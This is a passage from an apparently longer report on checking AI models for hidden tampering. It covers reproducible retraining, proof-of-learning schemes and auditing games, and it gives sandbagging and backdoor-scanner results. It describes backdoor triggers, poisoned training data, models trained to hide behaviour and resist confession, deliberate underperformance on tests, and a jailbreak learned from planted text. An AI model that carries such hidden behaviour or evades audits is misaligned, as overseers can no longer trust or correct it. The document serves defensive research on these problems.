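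To tell which case applies, the reviewer needs to know how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning and whether the misconduct would require a sentence with no innocent explanation. The reviewer also needs the raw text, because a summary may omit that sentence. The monitor reading the text must understand the subject, which the jury in Li and colleagues' experiment did not. AISI or another outside group can test all of this if it has access to the model.

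It is harder to check whether graders read the reasoning during training. A model whose training penalized incriminating sentences can produce the same harmless text as a model that never formed a harmful plan. The difference is in how the weights were trained, including the training of any earlier model whose outputs were used as training data. Outsiders currently have to take the developer's word for this history, much as compiler users had to trust the supplier before they could rebuild the compiler themselves.

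## Independent retraining and inspection of weights as checks on a model

If outsiders could repeat a model's training and compare the results, they would not have to trust the developer's account of how it was trained. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) gives compiler users a similar check. It needs a deterministic process, an independent second route to the same result, an exact test of whether the two results are equal, and source code that specifies what the result should do.

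Engineers can now make training give the same result every time, though doing so has drawbacks. They can then check whether two sets of weights are identical, but only if both runs use the same data, code and random numbers, so the second run repeats the first and isn't an independent check. The last requirement isn't met at all, because training data doesn't specify a model's behaviour.

### Why two training runs differ

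Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total, as in the earlier example of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3. A graphics chip, or GPU, splits a long sum into many parts and combines the partial totals. The order of addition depends on the type of chip and on how many chips share the work. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same language model on four GPUs instead of two and found that some of its predicted tokens changed. With the 4-bit numbers that make training cheaper, 18 times as many tokens changed as with 16-bit numbers.

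Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that runs with identical settings and random seeds differed by up to about 0.02 nats, a unit of prediction error. In some unstable runs, rounding could decide whether training stalled.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a deterministic calculation, which gives the same result every time on one machine, from a reproducible one, which gives the same result on different hardware. Most machine-learning software can already run deterministically, but reproducibility is harder because chips differ in many details. Some round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them. The same random seed also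 produces different numbers on different chips.

The company Gensyn wrote a library, RepOps, that enforces one convention for each of these details. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, so that other people can repeat any training step exactly on an ordinary computer.

Training Open-1B took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. The reproducible calculations were about five times slower than well-optimised ordinary software, and computing a hash of the model's state after every step brought the total slowdown to almost seven times. With ordinary software, the same GPUs would have finished in about four days. Because of the cost, Gensyn used only a tenth as much training text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B scores worse on standard tests.

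CertiSum needs less computation. It computes sums exactly and rounds only at the end, so the order of the additions no longer affects the result. With 4-bit numbers, a GPU's normal method is often exact already. CertiSum uses a quick test to recognise many of these cases, and slower exact arithmetic for the rest. It produced identical training states for an 8-billion-weight model on AMD and Nvidia chips. On AMD chips, training steps took 12% to 61% longer than with the same number format without exact sums, or up to 77% longer with smaller inputs. But these tests lasted only 200 steps, while Open-1B's training took roughly 85,000.

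Users also need to know that the model answering their questions is the one that auditors checked. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend regularly comparing a hash of the weights in use with the hash of the approved version. An outsider who can't reach the company's servers could instead compare the model's answers with those of an approved copy, if identical weights always gave identical answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a partial solution, a method that gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU for a model's linear layers, which are only part of the calculation.

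### What a matching rerun proves

Gensyn published Open-1B's training data and code, a copy of the weights from every hundredth step, and a hash for each step. An auditor can replay a step and compare the hashes. Replaying the whole run on one ordinary computer would take far too long, so Gensyn wants many auditors to divide the steps among themselves.

Auditors would have to replay nearly all of the training steps to reliably detect a small amount of poisoned data. Suppose a developer secretly adds 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to backdoor a model in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and spreads them over 10 of the 85,000 steps. Auditors who replay a random 1% of the steps have only about a 10% chance of including any of those 10. If they replay every step, the hashes will expose the extra documents.

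Earlier schemes could not require retraining to reproduce the weights exactly. In *proof of learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves copies of the weights during training and records the data used to produce each one. A verifier then repeats parts of the run and, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains, rejects the proof only if the resulting weights are "sufficiently different" from the saved ones. Honest developers need this tolerance because rounding can alter the weights, but a dishonest developer can try to hide a change within it.

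Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two checks. The developer commits to a random seed in advance, and the verifier tests whether a particular example was in the training data, relying on the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. The checks caught every attack then known in proof-of-learning research. Donaghy and colleagues object that such methods give only probable answers and could miss a backdoor, because planting one takes very few documents. The criticism is fair, but exact replay also gives only probable evidence until someone has replayed every step.

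Committing to a seed should also guard against the attack that Goldwasser and colleagues designed, in which a company hides a backdoor by choosing special random numbers. If the numbers had to come from a standard generator, the company would need to find a seed that produced the hidden pattern, which should be practically impossible.

Auditors still have to read the training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a developer who encodes finished weights in the training data and writes code that copies them into the model. A rerun would reproduce the weights exactly, even though no real training had taken place. The paper proposes that the verifier run the overall program and restrict the developer's code so that the weights can change only through ordinary training updates.

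A faithful rerun also reproduces the effects of poisoned data. If the 250 documents are in the published data, every auditor will get the same backdoored weights. The audit proposed by Donaghy and colleagues can, as they claim, detect backdoors from undisclosed data. An auditor can be certain which documents the developer used, but not of everything the model learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they say that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

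The auditors also share one piece of software with Gensyn, the proprietary library RepOps. If it contained a hidden change, the original run and every replay could produce the same altered weights. Replaying steps on Intel, ARM, Nvidia and Apple chips is a good check on the hardware, but not on the library. A separate team could apply the idea behind DDC by writing its own library to the same conventions and seeing whether it gets the same weights, though neither Gensyn nor the CertiSum researchers propose this. Exact sums would make it easier to match the weights, because the second library would not have to add numbers in the same order.

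A malicious deep-learning compiler can turn even correct weights into a backdoored program, as ImpNet showed. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* therefore argues that people need to know the origin of everything in the chain.

Few commercial developers are likely to publish as much as Gensyn did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) predicts that they will refuse to reveal their data and weights, so verifiers would have to work without direct access. Alternatively, an outside organisation could repeat the training under a legal duty of secrecy. Everyone else would then rely on that organisation, but it would have less reason than the developer to hide a problem.

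### Comparing models from different developers

If two developers train models from different random starting weights, almost all the finished weights will differ, even if the data is the same. DDC works despite a similar difference between compilers because their outputs still have to match. The outputs of two good language models need not match, since the models may write different correct programs in answer to the same request. People can therefore make only a rough comparison, based on the models' behaviour.

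*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of what such a comparison can miss. A poisoned model correctly names Lima as the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito, but if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user. On ordinary questions it is right about 88% of the time, the same as before the poisoning. If the phrase occurred in one prompt in a million, a tester who compared two models on 100,000 random prompts would have about a 10% chance of using it at least once.

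Comparing models while they are in use is more promising, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger. If one model approves a piece of code and another finds a serious flaw in it, a person can investigate. Banerjee and Aarne propose that governments buy AI systems from several developers so that employees can use each system to check the others' work. But models often disagree for innocent reasons, and an attacker could choose a payload that looks like an ordinary mistake.

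Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they share training data, much as programs in N-version programming can fail together when their programmers find the same thing difficult. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories in 2025, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned a way around its safety rules from that text. Any other model trained on the same repositories could have picked up the same weakness.

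A shared teacher model creates a similar problem, because a compromised teacher can pass poisoned examples to every developer who trains on its output. Subliminal learning adds less to this risk when developers use different base models, but many smaller developers start from the same openly available ones. Before relying on a second model, a buyer should ask which data, base model and teachers it shares with the first.

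### Blind audits of models with hidden behaviour

Researchers in *interpretability* look for patterns in the numbers a model computes while it processes text, because no disassembler can turn the model's weights into readable instructions. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to recognise one of these patterns, such as one that accompanies deception. A *sparse autoencoder* separates the numbers into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects.

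Researchers test these tools in *auditing games*, in which one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran. The auditors received five models and had to decide which ones were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and using probes, they classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one model that was sandbagging and wrongly flagged the three that were not. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

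The probes correctly pointed to deception in one model. But the opposing team had also taught the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, which caused false alarms. Training was more useful, because a single correct example restored every sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. The exercise involved only one team of auditors and a few models based on Meta's Llama, so its failure rate may not apply elsewhere.

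AuditBench gives a broader picture. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and submitted ten guesses. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Runs in which the investigator found the behaviour |
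|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper chooses the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| A change to the model's internal numbers that should make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the weights. Tools that examine the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but they made the investigator slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confession. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features about AI regulation and helped the investigator discover the model's hidden opposition to regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. Two of the helper tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

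These success rates are probably optimistic. The investigator had ten guesses and knew a behaviour was present, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors succeeded more often with models that talked more readily about their planted bias. A model that says little about its bias would be harder to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools that find planted behaviours may miss ones that arise naturally.

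The advantage of questioning a model over inspecting it may also disappear when the model's explanations are false or missing. *Pando* (2026) compared the two approaches on models that gave truthful explanations, false ones or none. When the explanations were truthful, questioning did at least as well as every internal tool. When they were false or missing, some internal tools did better than questioning, though most still failed. These latter results are more relevant to a deliberately corrupted model.

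In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a behaviour with a narrower trigger. They trained models to encourage political violence only if the user held extreme views and the violence would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name found nothing in 3,150 responses from seven models, even when they knew that extreme views were part of the trigger. Auditors who knew the name succeeded 17% of the time with their best method.

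Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble, and it could pick out poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the data. A real attacker might poison a far smaller share, as Souly and colleagues did, and a sample of 100 would then almost certainly contain no poisoned examples. Still, the result makes it more valuable to prove which data a model was trained on, because auditors could then check all of it without worrying that the developer had shown them the wrong files.

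### Scanners that look for triggers

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack is a tool built to find backdoors, and it relies on a model's tendency to memorise its training examples. It has the model generate text, looks for recurring phrases, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the tool detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in most of six models that wrote insecure code. The largest model had 14 billion weights.

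The scanner's record is much better than that of the auditing games, but it needs a trigger that appears as a recurring phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor with a trigger based on meaning, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 texts from the model related to it. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of passing all 13.

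*BackFlush* (2026) detects a backdoor without needing to find its trigger. It adds new backdoors to a suspect model and measures how easily the model learns them, since a model that already has a backdoor learns others more easily. The published demonstration of this detection step used a model with only a billion weights. Like Shen and colleagues' method of getting a model to output its own trigger, *BackFlush* requires permission to train the model.

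Other tools detect a backdoor only when its trigger appears in the input. Researchers have used probes to recognise when a Sleeper Agents model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports similar scores for a different method on a model with 8 billion weights, and perfect detection on a smaller test model built to defeat probes.

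A detector with such a score may still raise too many false alarms to be practical. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary inputs, a service handling a million requests would get about 10,000 false alarms. A developer would probably have to use the detector only for sensitive work, or accept missing some triggers to reduce the false alarms.

Even when researchers know the trigger, they may not be able to find the part of a model that causes the misbehaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Using sparse autoencoders, it found features that detected the phrase almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. A programmer who finds Thompson's extra instructions in an executable can see what they do and remove them, but someone who finds a suspicious feature in a model still has to show by experiment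 that it affects the model's behaviour.

The value of a clean scan therefore depends on the kind of backdoor. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of containing the kind of backdoor that Microsoft's scanner detected in 36 of 41 cases, and the scanner never flags a clean model. If the scanner finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 800. If the trigger is a subject or style that the scanner can't recognise, a clean scan leaves the chance at 1 in 100.
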